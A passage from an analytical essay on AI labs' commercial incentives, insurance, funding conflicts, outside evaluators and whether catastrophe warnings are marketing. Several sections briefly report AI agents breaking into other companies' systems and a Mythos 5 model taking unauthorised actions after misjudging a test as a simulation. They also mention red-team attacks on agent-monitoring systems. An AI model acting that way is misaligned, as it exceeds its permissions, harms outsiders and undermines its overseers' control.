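where n is the effective amount of safety training data, a is the cost with a perfectly trained model, b measures how expensive mistakes are, and β measures how quickly training reduces them. If β is 0.5, using four times as much data halves the part of the cost that comes from mistakes.

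Tsoy finds that competing firms generally spend more on safety than would be best for their combined profits. An invented example, calculated with Tsoy's formulas and leaving out the provider's fees, shows why. Two travel agencies with partly interchangeable services each make a profit of $57.6 million. For $7 million, one can train its chatbot to make fewer mistakes, which reduces its cost per booking by 7.5%. This raises its profit by $7.9 million before the cost of the training is subtracted, so the training is worth buying. But part of that gain comes from customers it takes from the other agency, whose profit falls by $1.9 million. Together the two agencies gain $6 million, which is less than the training costs.

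The second agency now has the same reason to buy the training. Once both have bought it, each makes about $1.1 million less than if neither had. Their customers benefit from lower prices and a more reliable chatbot. Competition here has the opposite effect from the one in most models of an AI race, because customers can tell which product is better and the firms pay for their own accidents.

The provider of an AI model has a weaker incentive to spend on safety because it negotiates its fees with each firm and receives only part of what its safety work is worth to them. If safety training would save the firms $10 million and the provider could get half of that in higher fees, it would spend at most $5 million on the training. Tsoy finds that the provider may spend too little, even though its work would benefit every firm that uses the model. In Tsoy's analysis, a legal minimum standard raises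 spending on safety, but a very strict one can reduce profits so much that firms adopt AI more slowly or the provider leaves the market.

Frontier labs correspond to the provider in the model, although they also sell directly to the public. The main version of the model has only one provider, so it doesn't show what happens when labs compete with each other. Tsoy also deliberately excludes catastrophic risks. The formula requires mistakes to be common enough for a company to collect examples of them and train them away, but nobody can collect thousands of examples of an AI takeover.

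Customers may even object to precautions against a catastrophe. Anthropic runs classifiers, programs that check conversations and block those that might help someone make a chemical or biological weapon. They sometimes block harmless work, and Anthropic's staff have to deal with complaints and requests for exemptions. A biologist whose question is blocked notices the inconvenience, but nobody notices if the classifiers prevent an attack. Karnofsky believes Anthropic wouldn't have made these protections as strong without something very like its Responsible Scaling Policy, which is voluntary.

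The grades in the *AI Safety Index* fit this distinction. No company did better on existential safety than on current harms, and seven of the nine did worse. Customers are probably part of the reason, since they care much more about current harms. But researchers also know far more about how to prevent an offensive answer than how to control a machine more capable than its makers, so labs would presumably do badly on existential safety even if customers demanded better.

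### Lawsuits and insurance

The law can make a company pay for harm to people who aren't its customers. OpenAI and Google face lawsuits from families who claim that chatbots encouraged relatives to kill themselves. The risk of being sued gives every lab a financial reason to prevent similar deaths, and competition doesn't remove that reason, because a careless rival can be sued too.

This incentive weakens when the damage could exceed what the company is worth. Suppose a lab worth $100 billion has a 1% chance this year of causing $1 trillion of damage. The expected damage is $10 billion, but its owners expect to lose only $1 billion. A precaution that halved the danger would be worth $5 billion to society but only $500 million to the owners. If it cost $2 billion, they would have no selfish reason to buy it.

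Insurance could narrow this gap. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (Trout 2025) argues that insurers can act like private regulators. An insurer that would have to pay for an accident can inspect a company, charge it less for being careful, or refuse to cover it. If the law required the lab in the example to buy $300 billion of cover, an annual premium equal to the insurer's expected payout would be $3 billion. Halving the danger would save the lab $1.5 billion a year in premiums, provided that the insurer could recognise the improvement. Together with the $500 million that the owners already stood to save, this would just cover the cost of the precaution.

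Insurance can also make companies more careless, since someone else pays for their accidents. Trout expects insurers to do the most good against catastrophes that harm outsiders, because neither customers nor ordinary liability puts enough pressure on companies to prevent these. Trout thinks AI companies won't buy this cover voluntarily and proposes a law requiring it. Ideally, the AI companies would own a specialised insurer that covers several of them. Each would then have a reason to worry about the others' safety, because one company's disaster would cost them all. Trout would also bar a lab from using an insurer that it alone owns, since that would amount to insuring itself.

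Trout works for a company that insures AI risks, though the company did not pay for the research. The proposal's main difficulty is setting a price, because insurers usually rely on records of past accidents and there has never been an AI catastrophe. An insurer might also charge too little to win business, which would bring back competitive pressure, this time among insurers.

### The race to the top

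Amodei has long argued that a lab can use competition to make its rivals safer. He explained this "Race to the Top" most fully in November 2026. Anthropic tries to show that a responsible practice is possible, then relies on employees, customers and the press to make other companies want it too. When a recruit joins because of such a practice, Amodei asks them to tell the companies they turned down. He writes that after a few recruits have done so, those companies almost always become much more interested in the practice.

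Safety frameworks are the best example. Anthropic published the first, and many companies modelled theirs on it. Williams and Freund add that these frameworks became a foundation for laws in California, New York and the European Union. Governments deserve some credit, since they persuaded companies at a 2024 summit in Seoul to promise their own frameworks. But governments found it easier to ask for something a leading lab was already doing, and Karnofsky thinks this is generally true of AI regulation.

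It is less clear that labs will copy expensive practices such as long delays, which cost far more than a framework or a report. Labs can also copy each other's retreats, and Williams and Freund worried that other companies would use Anthropic's decision in February as an excuse to weaken their own promises. By then, exceptions that apply when rivals are careless had become more common. Anthropic broadened its own in October 2024 and OpenAI added one six months later, though the order doesn't prove that OpenAI was copying.

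Amodei acknowledges that a leading company makes the whole field move faster by being ahead, even as it gains more influence over its rivals' safety practices. He thinks Anthropic's record justifies the strategy overall. That is difficult to check without knowing how fast and how carefully other labs would have worked if Anthropic had never existed.

Anthropic has taken further steps that no law yet requires. In October it gave six staff of METR, an independent evaluator, access similar to an employee's. It can't veto their reports, though it can insist on narrow redactions. Its policy now lets the Long-Term Benefit Trust request outside reviews of its risk reports and approve the reviewers. The White House Accord, which Anthropic's competitors also signed, calls for outside auditors. Amodei mentions the accord as similar to Anthropic's own step, but the accord came less than three weeks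 after his first essay on pacing, and the summer's break-ins had given everyone a reason to want more checks.

### Models the labs held back

Labs have sometimes put safety ahead of commercial advantage. At a Council on Foreign Relations *CEO Speaker Series* event, Amodei said that Anthropic had held back the first version of Claude for about six months because it wasn't sure how safe the technology was. OpenAI released ChatGPT first and won an audience that Anthropic has never matched.

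In April 2026 Anthropic gave its Mythos model only to a small group of trusted organisations. Mythos could find and exploit unknown flaws in widely used software, so a general release would have helped criminals as well as the people trying to fix the flaws. Anthropic gave up sales while the restriction lasted, but it gained publicity for the model's abilities.

Other restrictions came from the US government. It blocked Anthropic from offering Mythos to foreigners on 12 June and lifted the ban on 30 June, according to NDTV's *Global AI Firms Lag On Safety Measures, Report Warns*. *AISN #77* (Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks, 2026) reports that OpenAI at first limited GPT-5.6 to trusted partners at the government's request. These episodes show that a government can slow a release without waiting for every competitor to agree, though they are little evidence of whether a lab would restrain itself.

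The summer's accidents led both leading labs to stop some training. OpenAI paused some training for two weeks in August after its agents broke into Hugging Face. Anthropic stopped training unreleased models for several weeks after two incidents. In one, its Mythos 5 model took unauthorised actions during a British government security test. The model had concluded early on that it was in a simulation, and did not revise that conclusion after seeing evidence that it was connected to the real internet. Anthropic later delayed another training run by at least six weeks.

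In February, Karnofsky predicted that no frontier lab would slow down significantly by itself because of a policy like Anthropic's. Six months later, two of them stopped for weeks because of accidents rather than a policy threshold. Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks* that Anthropic had also moved about 150 product engineers to security work since April.

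Competition did not prevent these pauses and may have encouraged them. Both companies were reportedly preparing to go public, and Nolan describes them as competing to look more careful about safety without losing customers to each other. They also had a practical reason to stop, since both traced the behaviour partly to training that rewarded models for reaching a goal by any means, and customers don't want an agent that breaks into other companies' computers. Everyone could see these accidents, and visible accidents are the kind that lose a company business. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee, welcomed the pauses but told Nolan that the industry needed "predictable, verifiable pacing across the frontier, not just ad hoc decisions to slow down".

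## How money affects who can speak about risk

The public learns about the dangers of AI mainly from lab employees, specialists who study the labs' models, and journalists. Many of them have some financial tie to the industry. A tie gives someone a reason to stay quiet, or sometimes to exaggerate, but it doesn't show that they did either. Better evidence of influence would be a contract that forbids criticism, a paper changed at a company's insistence, or a comparison showing that people with industry money reach different conclusions from people without it.

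### What employees stand to lose

Labs pay their staff partly in shares or options that vest, meaning employees earn them gradually by staying. Suppose a lab promises a researcher 8,000 shares, a quarter of them after each year of work. After two years she owns 4,000. If the price is then $100, her shares are worth $400,000, and resigning would cost her the other $400,000 she would get by staying two more years. If the price fell by 20%, she would lose $80,000 on the shares she already owns.

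An AI company employee who owns shares in the company may be unable to sell them. Staff of an unlisted company can usually sell only when the company arranges a sale, and after a listing they typically have to wait some months. Until then, much of the employee's wealth depends on the company. One employee's criticism rarely moves a share price, so the risk of losing unvested shares is probably a stronger reason not to fall out with an employer. Colleagues' opinions may matter even more. Someone who spends every day with people who think their lab is the careful one may come to agree without thinking about money.

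Anthropic's leaders seem worried about money's influence on their employees. Fortune (2026) reports that the company asks job candidates how they would feel if it gave up its AI ambitions for safety reasons and its shares fell to zero. One candidate admitted to answering that they would not be happy. Axios' *Anthropic candidates face blunt money question* (2026) adds that Dario Amodei has questioned whether newer employees are joining for the right reasons. He can't learn much from the interview, because most candidates can guess which answer he wants.

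### OpenAI's exit agreements

In May 2024 the journalist Kelsey Piper reported in Vox that OpenAI had been asking departing employees to promise never to criticise it, and to keep the promise secret. Anyone who refused could lose shares that had already vested. OpenAI could also exclude former employees from share sales.

Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher, left OpenAI in April 2024 because he no longer trusted it to behave responsibly. Departing employees could lose their vested shares if they didn't sign a promise not to criticize the company. Kokotajlo refused to sign, although he believed this would cost him about 85% of his family's wealth. After Vox reported the terms in May, Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said that the company had never taken back anyone's vested shares and that he hadn't known about the provision. Vox then published company documents that contained such terms and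 bore his signature. Within days, OpenAI told former employees that it would not cancel their shares, and released most of them from the promise. Kokotajlo kept his shares.

OpenAI used money here to restrict criticism directly, whether or not Altman knew about it. We can't tell how many former employees would otherwise have spoken out. Anthropic had put similar restrictions in some severance agreements, and one of its founders said that July that it would not enforce them against people who raised safety concerns.

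In June 2024, thirteen current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published an open letter calling for a "right to warn" about AI. Four still worked at OpenAI and two came from Google DeepMind, though The Verge's *Former OpenAI employees say whistleblower protection on AI safety is not enough* describes all thirteen as former OpenAI employees. The signers asked companies to stop punishing criticism about risk, to set up anonymous ways to report concerns, and not to retaliate against people who went public after other channels had failed. Ordinary whistleblower laws mostly protect people who report illegal acts, and much of what worried the signers was legal.

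California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in force since January 2026, protects employees whose job is to assess or manage the risk of serious safety incidents. They can report a specific and substantial danger to the state's attorney general, federal authorities or certain people inside the company, and the company can't use a contract to stop them. The largest developers must also offer an anonymous reporting channel. But an engineer who trains models and has no safety duties may not qualify, and the act doesn't protect anyone for talking to a newspaper. European Union rules, which have covered breaches of the EU's AI Act since August 2026, do protect some people who go public.

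### The July letter

In July 2026, more than 1,100 employees of AI companies signed "Pacing the Frontier", which asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools needed to deliberately slow automated AI development. It did not ask anyone to slow down yet. On the first day, akrolsmir's (2026) copy of the list had 1,134 signers, including 533 from Anthropic, 330 from OpenAI, 191 from Google and 62 from Meta. Willison gives a later total of 1,324.

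The signers weren't defying their employers, so the letter doesn't prove that people who hold shares can speak freely. Anthropic and OpenAI both endorsed it, and Amodei and OpenAI's chief scientist signed it. Altman said OpenAI had helped shape its language, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). A slowdown that applied to every lab would also harm each company much less than slowing down alone. Even so, 267 of the first 1,134 signers stayed anonymous, so some apparently still saw a risk in giving their names.

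Most employees didn't sign the letter. Mowshowitz's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* reproduces a calculation that 9.8% of Anthropic's staff, 3.3% of OpenAI's and 1.9% of Google DeepMind's had signed by the first evening. The staff numbers came from LinkedIn, where 5,567 people listed Anthropic as their employer. A month later, Fortune put Anthropic's workforce at more than 2,500, so the share who signed could be as high as a fifth. People have many reasons not to sign a letter, such as disagreeing with it.

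The letter's organisers chose mild wording. Nate Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, objected to the opening statement that a better future with AI "is not guaranteed". He said experts disagree about whether the chance of AI destroying civilisation is 2–20% or above 90%, and that nobody would describe a bridge with such odds of collapse that way. Mowshowitz thinks stronger wording would have lost signatures. The letter may well understate what many signers believe, but a wish for broad agreement explains this at least as well as money does.

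Some employees have argued publicly against a possible source of revenue for their companies. Earlier in the year, nearly a thousand people at Google and OpenAI signed a letter urging their companies to resist military pressure to loosen limits on the use of AI, according to TechRadar's *Hundreds of Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter*. Both companies were reportedly negotiating for work that Anthropic had refused to do on the Pentagon's terms.

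### Coxon leaves and Hubinger stays

Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old researcher, resigned from Anthropic on 8 September 2026. He had worked on pretraining, the first stage of building a model, for three years, mostly at OpenAI. He wrote that both companies were "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence and gambling with our lives". Stanciuc (2026), in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*, writes that Coxon thought the companies' safety work was inadequate given the pressure on them, though he didn't call it fake, and that he thought private companies shouldn't be making such decisions alone.

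Coxon had been at Anthropic for four months, and its employees' shares don't start to vest until they have worked there for six. He told Axios that he therefore had nothing to gain from "juicing up Anthropic's valuation" (*Anthropic whistleblower gave up his equity to leave the company*, 2026). He still owned OpenAI shares. A warning that frightened investors away from the whole industry would make those shares less valuable, while one that hurt only Anthropic might help them, but he criticised both companies. He also said he hadn't seen Anthropic compromise safety to keep up with competitors, though he worried that it would have to.

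Critics soon pointed to links between Coxon and investors in Anthropic. Erick Erickson, in Townhall, writes that Coxon held a 2022 scholarship from Good Ventures, the foundation of Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz, who invested early in Anthropic. He also says that the first three accounts to spread Coxon's post belonged to people whose groups received money through a fund linked to another Anthropic investor, Jaan Tallinn. Even if all this is true, a scholarship from four years earlier doesn't show that anyone influenced Coxon's resignation. Coxon gave up a large sum by leaving when he did. Erickson also says that Moskovitz led Anthropic's first major funding round, but Anthropic's 2021 announcement listed Tallinn as the lead investor and Moskovitz as a participant.

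The next day Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, replied that Coxon was right. He personally thought there was more than a 10% chance that AI would kill everyone within a decade, and said that Anthropic did not yet have a plan to align superintelligence and was "not clearly on track to" have one. He kept his job, so an employee can evidently say such things in public, at least at Anthropic, where the chief executive also says alarming things. Other subjects may be harder to discuss, and an employee who told customers to stop buying Claude would test the company's tolerance much more.

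Coxon also said that executives and senior researchers soften their language in the press but admit their fears in private. Indulgexpress' *Anthropic researcher resigns, makes shocking claims about superintelligence* quotes him as saying that they do this "to sound sensible". If his account is accurate, the difference between their public and private speech is real, but the motive he gave was reputation rather than money. When Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of the methods behind modern AI, left Google in 2023, he said he wanted to talk about the dangers of AI without having to consider how this affected the company.

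### When companies pay for research

Mohamed and Moustafa Abdalla compared the technology industry with the tobacco industry in *The Grey Hoodie Project* (2021). Tobacco companies paid for academic research partly to improve their reputation and partly to find scientists who would be useful to them. The Abdallas argued that large technology companies could influence academics in similar ways. They found that 58% of the AI professors they studied at four prominent universities had received money from such companies.

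They showed how common these ties were, but not what effect they had. The evidence on tobacco is much stronger. In 1998 Deborah Barnes and Lisa Bero examined 106 review articles on passive smoking. Of the 31 whose authors had ties to the tobacco industry, 29 concluded that passive smoking wasn't harmful. Only 10 of the other 75 did. A similar study of AI would compare what researchers with and without industry funding conclude about the same risk. It would be harder to interpret, because tobacco companies wanted people to think their product was safe, while several AI companies say that theirs could be catastrophic.

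Academics now depend on companies for models and jobs as well as grants. In a 2023 article in *Science*, Nur Ahmed, Muntasir Wahed and Neil Thompson found that industry's share of the largest AI models rose from 11% in 2010 to 96% in 2021. About 70% of new AI PhDs in North America took industry jobs in 2020, up from 21% in 2004. A university researcher who wants to study the most capable models usually needs permission from a company, and may later want to work for it. This dependence may affect which questions researchers ask more than which answers they report.

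Companies have also tried to change what their own researchers published. In 2020 Google told Timnit Gebru, who co-led its AI ethics team, to withdraw a paper on the risks of large language models or remove the names of its Google authors. She lost her job in the dispute, though Google said she had resigned. Reuters reported that year that Google managers had asked other researchers to "strike a positive tone". Wired reported that Tom Cunningham, an economist who left OpenAI in 2025 and now works at the AI evaluator METR, had told OpenAI colleagues that the company's economic research was turning into advocacy. OpenAI defended the research as rigorous.

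Money can also affect what outside researchers are free to say. Epoch AI built a difficult mathematics test called FrontierMath with money from OpenAI, under a contract that stopped it from revealing OpenAI's role until about the time OpenAI launched its o3 model in December 2024. Some of the mathematicians who wrote the problems hadn't known who was paying. Epoch AI later admitted that it should have insisted on being more open. No evidence in this case shows that the funding changed a result, but the contract kept Epoch AI from disclosing a fact that readers of OpenAI's impressive score would have wanted to know.

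### Donors with a stake in Anthropic

Most outside safety groups depend on donations. The largest donor in the field is probably Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, which gets most of its money from Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna. Epoch AI's *Funders* lists about $26 million from Coefficient Giving in 2026, including one gift of $22.7 million in October.

Moskovitz and Tuna put their Anthropic shares into a nonprofit in early 2025, according to Forbes reporting cited in Protos' *Viral report alleges Anthropic's AI safety watchdog conflicted*. Forbes valued the stake at $500 million that year and later estimated that it was at most 0.8% of the company. At 0.8%, it would have been worth about $490 million at Anthropic's March 2025 valuation and $7.7 billion at its May 2026 valuation. Moskovitz says that the foundation holds all the shares and that he gets no personal benefit.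 His foundation could still give away far more if Anthropic does well, so people who depend on its grants have a reason to want Anthropic to succeed.

The stock-market listing could make such donations much larger. The shares that Anthropic's founders have pledged to give away were worth about $130 billion at the first day's closing price, and employees' matched donations will add to this. It is unclear how much will go to AI safety, but even 1% of the founders' shares would be worth $1.3 billion. Many groups that might criticise Anthropic would then have good reason to hope for money from its founders. The founders could weaken this incentive to avoid criticism by selling their shares early and letting people with no tie to the company choose the recipients.

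### Is METR independent?

When Amodei proposed embedded evaluators, he gave METR as an example. David Sacks told him to "stop pretending METR is independent when it is intertwined with Anthropic's investors and staff", Townhall reports. Bass (2026), a writer whose post drew millions of views, claimed that METR was "on Anthropic's payroll" because Moskovitz's Anthropic shares fund groups that fund METR. He argued that METR therefore could not afford to harm Anthropic, and that the same money funded frightening journalism that increased demand for METR's work.

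METR says it has never accepted money from AI companies and can't take donations from employees of frontier labs. The labs do give it large amounts of free model use that would otherwise be expensive. Its named donors include the Packard Foundation, the Pew Charitable Trusts, Schmidt Sciences, the British government's AI Security Institute and individuals from the trading firm Jane Street. The American Conservative says Open Philanthropy also funds METR. METR's published list of donors, which is incomplete, includes neither Open Philanthropy nor Good Ventures.

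Bass's payroll claim conflicts with METR's account, and one of the connections he describes is unconfirmed. Good Ventures has also reported $10.1 billion in assets, including hundreds of public stocks, so it would survive if Anthropic failed. But METR does have donors with ties to Anthropic. It has received money on the recommendation of the Survival and Flourishing Fund, which directs much of Tallinn's giving. Eric Schmidt, who co-founded Schmidt Sciences, invested in Anthropic's 2021 funding round, and Jane Street has owned Anthropic shares.

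METR has close personal ties to AI companies. Infobae's *Quién está detrás de METR* (2026) reports that its staff include former employees of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. METR began as a team at a research centre run by Paul Christiano, who was also a trustee of Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust in 2023. In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, SE Gyges (2026) quotes METR's disclosure that some of its staff have "strong social ties" to employees of AI companies, and that it shares a research centre with some of them. Gyges argues that an accountant with comparable ties would have to withdraw from an audit, and that METR has too few staff and no authority that Anthropic couldn't take away.

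These are good reasons not to treat METR as a regulator, but they don't show that it has been lenient with Anthropic, and its published work provides some evidence that it hasn't. In March 2026 one of its staff spent three weeks attacking Anthropic's systems for monitoring AI agents and found several new vulnerabilities, according to METR's list of publications. A similar test at OpenAI in October also found several. In May, METR (2026) published the original and revised versions of its review of an Anthropic risk report and explained what had changed, so readers can check whether it softened its conclusions. A stronger test would be to compare how METR judges similar faults at Anthropic and at rival companies, which none of these critics has done.

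METR raised commitments of about $71 million in the six months to August 2026. With that much money from many sources, it doesn't need to please any one donor. But it depends on the labs for access, which is probably a bigger threat to its independence than Moskovitz's shares are.

### What embedded evaluators may publish

Reuters reported in October that Anthropic and OpenAI both initially sought significant control over what outside reviewers could publish, because they feared losing trade secrets. The details of how a lab trains a model can be valuable to rivals and also essential to judging the model's safety. Anthropic then became more flexible, and NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push* describes three levels of access. Evaluators at the first level need Anthropic's approval to publish, while those at the second and third, including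 METR, don't.

| Evaluator | What it can see | The lab's control over publication |
|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Roughly what Anthropic's own risk assessors see, except customer data, legally privileged information and model architecture | Narrow redactions, which METR can dispute publicly |
| SecureBio at Anthropic | Material for reviewing the chemical and biological weapons chapter of a risk report | Anthropic must approve publication |
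| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Selected models, training data, monitoring systems and approved staff | OpenAI can ask for redactions of confidential information, including evidence behind a conclusion |

OpenAI cannot ask Apollo to remove a finding simply because it is unfavourable. But Apollo can publish what it learns from talking to an employee only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently, according to Mowshowitz in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*. If OpenAI refuses to confirm it, Apollo can say so. For example, if an engineer said that managers had cut a test short, Apollo might be able to report only that OpenAI declined to confirm a statement relevant to its conclusions, unless it found records of the test.

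Altman promised evaluators "employee-like access" in September. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the safety research group Nightingale, told Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that only two of OpenAI's four evaluators seemed able to talk to its employees and that none could read its internal Slack messages. She said employees can point out what outsiders are missing. OpenAI replied that evaluators can ask to speak to more people, that no standards yet exist for this kind of work, and that it expects to deepen its relationships with the evaluators. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) reports that METR's work at OpenAI is narrower than METR had proposed.

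Some evaluators also have commercial ties to the labs. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says that evaluators should hold no equity in a company they evaluate, but Anthropic pays Accenture, a consultancy, to evaluate it. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* that Anthropic admits pooled or government funding would be better. The American Conservative puts the payment at $1 billion over five years. One of OpenAI's four evaluators is Goodfire, in which Anthropic invested in 2025. According to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, Goodfire's work is mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, though it will also publish its findings.

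There is good evidence that it matters who pays from pollution audits in the Indian state of Gujarat, where factories used to choose and pay their own auditors. Esther Duflo and three other economists ran an experiment that assigned auditors to some factories at random. A central fund paid these auditors, and other inspectors sometimes checked their work. They were about 80% less likely to report falsely that a factory met the legal limit, and the factories began to pollute less. The experiment changed several things at once, so the payment alone may not explain the result. But AI labs could copy all of these changes by paying into a common fund and letting somebody else choose the evaluators and check their work.

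### Journalists and AI companies

AI companies also pay news organisations. OpenAI has licensed articles from the Associated Press, the Financial Times, News Corp, The Atlantic, Vox Media and others to train its models or answer users' questions. The News Corp deal was reportedly worth more than $250 million over five years. Other publishers have sued, including The New York Times, which filed a case against OpenAI and Microsoft in 2023. Mother Jones discloses in its article on OpenAI's evaluators that its parent organisation has also sued OpenAI. A publisher might want to keep OpenAI happy if it has a licensing deal, or might gain from making the company look bad if it is suing.

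Some owners of news outlets have interests in AI too. Jeff Bezos, who founded Amazon, owns the Washington Post, and Amazon is a major shareholder in Anthropic. Marc Benioff bought TIME in 2018, and his company, Salesforce, later invested in Anthropic. Musk's SpaceX owns the xAI lab and X, the social network where Coxon, Hubinger and Bass published their posts. In April 2026 OpenAI bought TBPN, a daily talk show about the technology business, and said the show would remain editorially independent.

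Donors who worry about AI also fund journalism. The Tarbell Center for AI Journalism supports reporters at several outlets, and Bass accuses it of promoting fear with money that comes partly from Anthropic's success. He lists The Verge, TIME and the Los Angeles Times among the outlets that publish its work, but doesn't identify any story that a donor changed.

When Vox exposed OpenAI's exit agreements, it had ties to both OpenAI and an investor in its rival Anthropic. The foundation of James McClave, an early investor in Anthropic, helps pay for the section of Vox that published the story. Less than two weeks later, Vox Media announced its licensing deal with OpenAI. Vox now discloses both ties. OpenAI's documents were genuine and the company changed its policy because of them, even though a suspicious reader could say that an Anthropic investor had paid for an attack on a rival.

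Money sometimes influences what newspapers print. Graham Beattie and three other economists found that American newspapers gave less coverage to safety recalls by car manufacturers that had advertised with them more regularly. Researchers could run a similar test for AI by comparing how outlets covered OpenAI's accidents before and after signing licensing deals with the company. They would need to account for the number of accidents, which rose sharply in 2026, and for the publishers that were suing OpenAI.

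## Whether warnings of catastrophe are a way of selling AI

Many people who distrust AI companies think their warnings of catastrophe are a kind of advertising. The argument usually has four steps:

1. Talk of catastrophe makes AI seem extremely powerful.
2. AI that seems powerful attracts investors and customers.
3. The companies know this, and it is partly why they warn of catastrophe.
4. So the public should discount the warnings.

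The AI Now Institute, a research group critical of large technology companies, argued in 2025 that AI companies keep attracting investment by insisting that AGI is close, and that warnings about extinction often help them do so. In its view, these warnings make flawed systems look all-powerful and encourage governments to treat AI as an arms race with China. AI Now compares this to the Streisand effect, in which trying to suppress something draws more attention to it, because people who want to restrain the AI industry end up promoting it.

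This could happen even if everyone who warns about AI is sincere. The Daily Wire's *Only a few people win from AI hysteria. Everyone else loses*, from the political right, casts more doubt on their motives and points to the money at stake for a company about to sell shares.

To support its view that the systems are overrated, AI Now cited a survey from early 2025 in which 76% of nearly 500 AI researchers doubted that scaling up existing methods would produce AGI. But AI doesn't have to be all-powerful to be dangerous. The agents that broke into other companies' computers in the summer of 2026 did so despite their flaws.

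### Does fear bring in money?

Some experimental evidence suggests that alarming talk makes AI seem more powerful. Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, found that people who had just read headlines about AI threatening humanity rated it as more capable of causing such a disaster, by about a quarter of a point on a scale from 1 to 5. The researchers didn't ask whether the headlines made people more willing to pay for a chatbot or buy shares in an AI lab.

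A company can also impress investors without frightening them. In the two years after OpenAI released ChatGPT, Nvidia's market value rose from $421 billion to $3.4 trillion. During that time its chief executive, Jensen Huang, told a New Yorker writer that AI was "no different than how microwaves work" and that he had never worried about it. But Nvidia was selling chips that were in high demand, and a start-up without a product has a greater need to win investors with a story about the future.

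Warnings probably helped the labs in their early years. OpenAI's first donors were backing a nonprofit with a public mission, and Jaan Tallinn had worried about AI for years before he led Anthropic's first funding round. But because Tallinn was already worried, Anthropic didn't need to frighten him into investing.

Fear also drives people away. Newport, in *Anthropic just threatened to kill billions of people. This is not okay*, accuses AI companies of building tools they themselves describe as weapons and then bragging about it. He thinks they are acting against their commercial interests, probably because of an ideology. He also mentions that Gary Marcus, a well-known critic of the industry, has called for a boycott of Anthropic's and OpenAI's consumer products. The Straits Times reports that the warnings have led politicians from both American parties to try to slow AI down.

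Investors don't seem to treat the warnings as a selling point either. When a draft of Anthropic's prospectus leaked in September 2026, Byron Deeter, whose firm had invested in the company, went on television and praised its "unique set of disclosures". But he also played down the warnings, saying people were "just reacting to a draft". He would have had little reason to do this if he thought they made the shares more attractive.

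### What the labs' leaders said as the money grew

In February 2015, before OpenAI existed, Sam Altman wrote that superhuman AI was "probably the greatest threat to the continued existence of humanity". His warnings became milder as the company grew. In November 2023 he said he didn't think everyone would go extinct, and in an essay the following September he didn't mention extinction. In October 2024 Dario Amodei published a long essay about how much good AI could do, partly because people thought of him as a "doomer".

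Warnings seem to have become less common between 2015 and 2024, as the labs sought larger sums. One would expect the reverse if the warnings were mainly a sales technique. Altman may have exaggerated the danger while it was useful and stopped when it wasn't, or he may have changed his mind. His early statements are hard to explain as advertising because he hadn't yet founded an AI company, though he helped to found one later in 2015.

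Both men sounded more alarmed again in 2026, when their companies were preparing to go public. City AM's *Anthropic touts ‘strongest safeguards’ as AI warning dogs IPO push* mentions claims that their alarm was "marketing hype" before the listings. But the break-ins happened in the same months, so the timing fits an honest change of mind equally well.

Private conversations would be better evidence than public statements, because people who work on AI have no need to sell it to their colleagues. When Jacob Coxon left Anthropic that September, he said that people building AI sincerely believe it could kill everyone by the end of the decade and that this was not a marketing trick. According to Insider.gr's *«Η AI θα σκοτώσει όλους τους ανθρώπους»*, he said his colleagues called the current period "crunchtime" and "endgame". If he is also right that senior people soften their language for the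 press, they express more worry in private than in public, the opposite of what we would expect if the warnings were advertising. This is only one man's account, but Evan Hubinger largely agreed with him.

### What a self-serving warning is worth

Even if a company warns of catastrophe only to make money, this doesn't show that its products are safe. Suppose a listener thinks there is a 10% chance that AI is seriously dangerous. Suppose also that a lab would be 90% likely to issue a warning if the danger were real, and 30% likely if it weren't. Hearing the warning should raise the listener's estimate to 25%. If the lab would be 90% likely to warn in either case, because warnings help sales, the warning carries no information, and the estimate should stay at 10% rather than fall.

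*Isn't this all just fear-mongering by AI leaders to increase status*, by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, argues that whether the danger is real doesn't depend on whether talking about it is profitable. Yudkowsky and Soares, whose book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* argues for stopping the race to build superhuman AI, think people should be cynical about what chief executives say. They note that Altman listed dangers such as disinformation to Congress in 2023 without mentioning extinction. But they think the only way to learn how a very capable machine would behave is to examine arguments about the machine.

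They also point out that researchers were warning about superhuman AI years before the labs existed. They say they told Altman and Elon Musk that founding OpenAI seemed foolish, and advised Amodei against his push to build ever larger models. They list worried people outside the industry, including academics, the late Pope, members of Congress and Lina Khan, who chaired the Federal Trade Commission and in 2023 guessed a 15% chance that AI would kill everyone.

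Khan is a lawyer, so her guess shows that concern had spread beyond the industry but is little evidence of whether that concern was justified. Yudkowsky and Soares have a book to sell, and their institute depends on donations. But they are asking governments to stop the labs, so they are unlikely to be trying to help the labs sell AI.

The same is true of a statement from October 2025 that called for a ban on developing superintelligence until there was strong public support and broad scientific agreement that it would be safe. According to The Decoder's *The AI Pause group is back with another warning about superintelligence*, more than 1,000 experts and public figures signed it. They included Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the world's most cited AI researchers. Yann LeCun, then chief AI scientist at Meta, had recently called Amodei "intellectually dishonest" for warning about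 AGI while building it. That complaint is about Amodei's conduct and doesn't apply to Bengio, who isn't competing to build AGI.

Discounting what the companies say is reasonable, but it doesn't remove the other evidence. It also leaves out people who believe both that the danger is real and that the companies are exploiting it.

### Do warnings distract from present harms?

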